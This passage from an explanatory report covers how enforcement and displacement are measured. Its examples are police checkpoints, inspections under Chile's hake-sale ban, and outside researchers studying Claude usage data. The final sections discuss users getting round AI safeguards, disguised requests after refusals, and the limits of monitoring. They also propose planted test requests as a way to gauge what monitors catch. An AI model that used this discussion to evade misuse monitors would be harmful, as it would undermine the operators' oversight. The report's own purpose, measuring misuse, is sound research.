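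Daytime accidents rose at the rotating stations during the campaign, though not significantly. This hints at another kind of displacement, since drivers may have travelled earlier to avoid the evening checks.

Unpredictable enforcement is not always best. Banerjee and colleagues used their results to simulate other campaigns. For drivers who did not know what to expect, the best campaign lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that police might be on any road. If drivers had known from the start how intensive the checks would be and how long they would continue, a 20-day campaign with 90% of checkpoints on the main road would have worked better.

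### A ban on selling hake in Chile

A Chilean experiment came closer to measuring the offence itself. Chile bans the sale of hake, a threatened fish, each September while it breeds. In 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service to send inspectors to randomly chosen groups of street markets (*Slippery Fish*, 2022). A vendor caught selling hake faced a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

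The researchers also sent trained "mystery shoppers" on about 900 visits to fish stalls during the ban. The shoppers posed as ordinary customers and asked for hake even when none was on display. Inspectors' fines measure recorded incidents, while the shoppers' visits gave a measure much closer to actual harm. But the shoppers could find out only whether a stall would sell hake, not how much it sold.

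Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points. But some vendors had started to hide the fish, or to put it on ice and claim it was caught before the ban. When the researchers included this hidden and "frozen" hake, the effect shrank to 13.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding it or selling it as "frozen".

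The fourth premise matters here because open sales in the control markets fell by 21 points over the same period without any inspections. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the inspections would have appeared to reduce open sales by about 39 points, more than twice their real effect.

The design of the inspections mattered too. The table gives the effect on the share of stalls selling hake in any form.

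| Type of inspection | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | −6.0 |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19.2 |
| High frequency | −7.0 |
| Low frequency | −16.2 |

The gap between predictable and unpredictable schedules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Vendors moved between markets during the week, and those who saw inspectors at only one tended to keep selling at the others. This last finding is less certain because inspectors chose which market to visit within each group.

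Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that frequent visits backfired by teaching vendors how to evade them. The weekly pattern fits this explanation, since vendors who had more visits were selling more hake by the end of the month. But the overall difference between high and low frequency could easily be chance (p = 0.28), so it is too weak a basis for advising operators to monitor less often.

The researchers also looked for hake moving into markets without inspectors, which would have made the inspections seem more effective than they were. Markets with links to inspected ones, such as a shared supplier, sold slightly less hake. The estimates are imprecise but show no sign of displacement.

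In some areas the fisheries service also told shoppers about the ban through letters, flyers and posters. Where it did this without inspections, sales of hake in any form fell by 13.1 points, about as much as under inspections, though this estimate too was just short of conventional statistical significance. No vendor in these areas hid or froze hake, and hiding fish from an inspector doesn't help to sell it to customers who don't want it.

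The campaign also exposed a weakness of surveys. Customers in the campaign areas reported a much larger fall in their own hake purchases than customers in inspected areas did, although mystery shoppers found similar effects on sales. The researchers suspect that people who had just read about the ban were less willing to admit to buying hake. A victim survey is less prone to this problem because victims have less reason to be embarrassed by their answers, but a company that asked users about their own misuse would have the same problem.

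### Outside access to AI usage data

Most of these tests need data that only the operator has. An AI company can sample its own unflagged conversations, but outsiders have to trust its choice of questions and its answers.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes an attempt to let outside researchers study this data. In spring 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They used Anthropic Insights, the company's tool for sorting conversations into categories, and received only the categories and their sizes. Anthropic could review the work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules, but could not stop the researchers from publishing unflattering results.

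The three studies covered how people work with AI, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves. None was designed to measure misuse, and the arrangement would limit a study of displacement in several ways. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the data left out business customers and anyone who reaches the models through the company's API, so it would miss misuse that moved from the chatbot to automated access. The tool also drops any category with too few users or conversations, which would hide the rarest misuse.

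Before sharing the results, Anthropic removed or altered categories that described how users got round its safeguards, but kept most of those that described what users were trying to do. These changes affected 3 to 4.3% of the conversations it reviewed in each study. The categories describing evasion are the best evidence of disguise, but the company has good reason not to publish a guide to evasion. It could let vetted researchers count them without making the methods public.

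Even the remaining categories are a poor basis for estimating how common misuse is. Anthropic warns that the tool tends to report problems, sometimes where there hardly is one, and that two runs on the same data will produce different categories. To estimate prevalence, Anthropic recommends asking a question with fixed answers. But outside researchers can't read the conversations to check the answers. They first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's users.

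The limits protect people, whose conversations with a chatbot can reveal an illness, a bankruptcy or a failing marriage. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results. They could not identify anyone, though they linked one category to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per category substantially, which will make identification even harder but also hide more of the rare misuse.

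Some of the most useful tests would intrude more on users' privacy than this. To learn whether people disguise their requests after a refusal, researchers would have to follow the same users over time, whereas each of these studies drew a separate random sample. Capture-recapture between two AI companies would require matching people across their records. Anthropic's list of what an attacker might try to do begins with connecting a named person to their use of Claude. A trusted intermediary could do the matching and release only the totals, but users would have to accept that someone was comparing their accounts.

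Planted cases avoid the problem because testers write the requests themselves, so no user's conversation is involved. A company could let outsiders send the same kinds of test requests before and after each change to its safeguards. It could then publish the share its monitors caught alongside its count of banned accounts.
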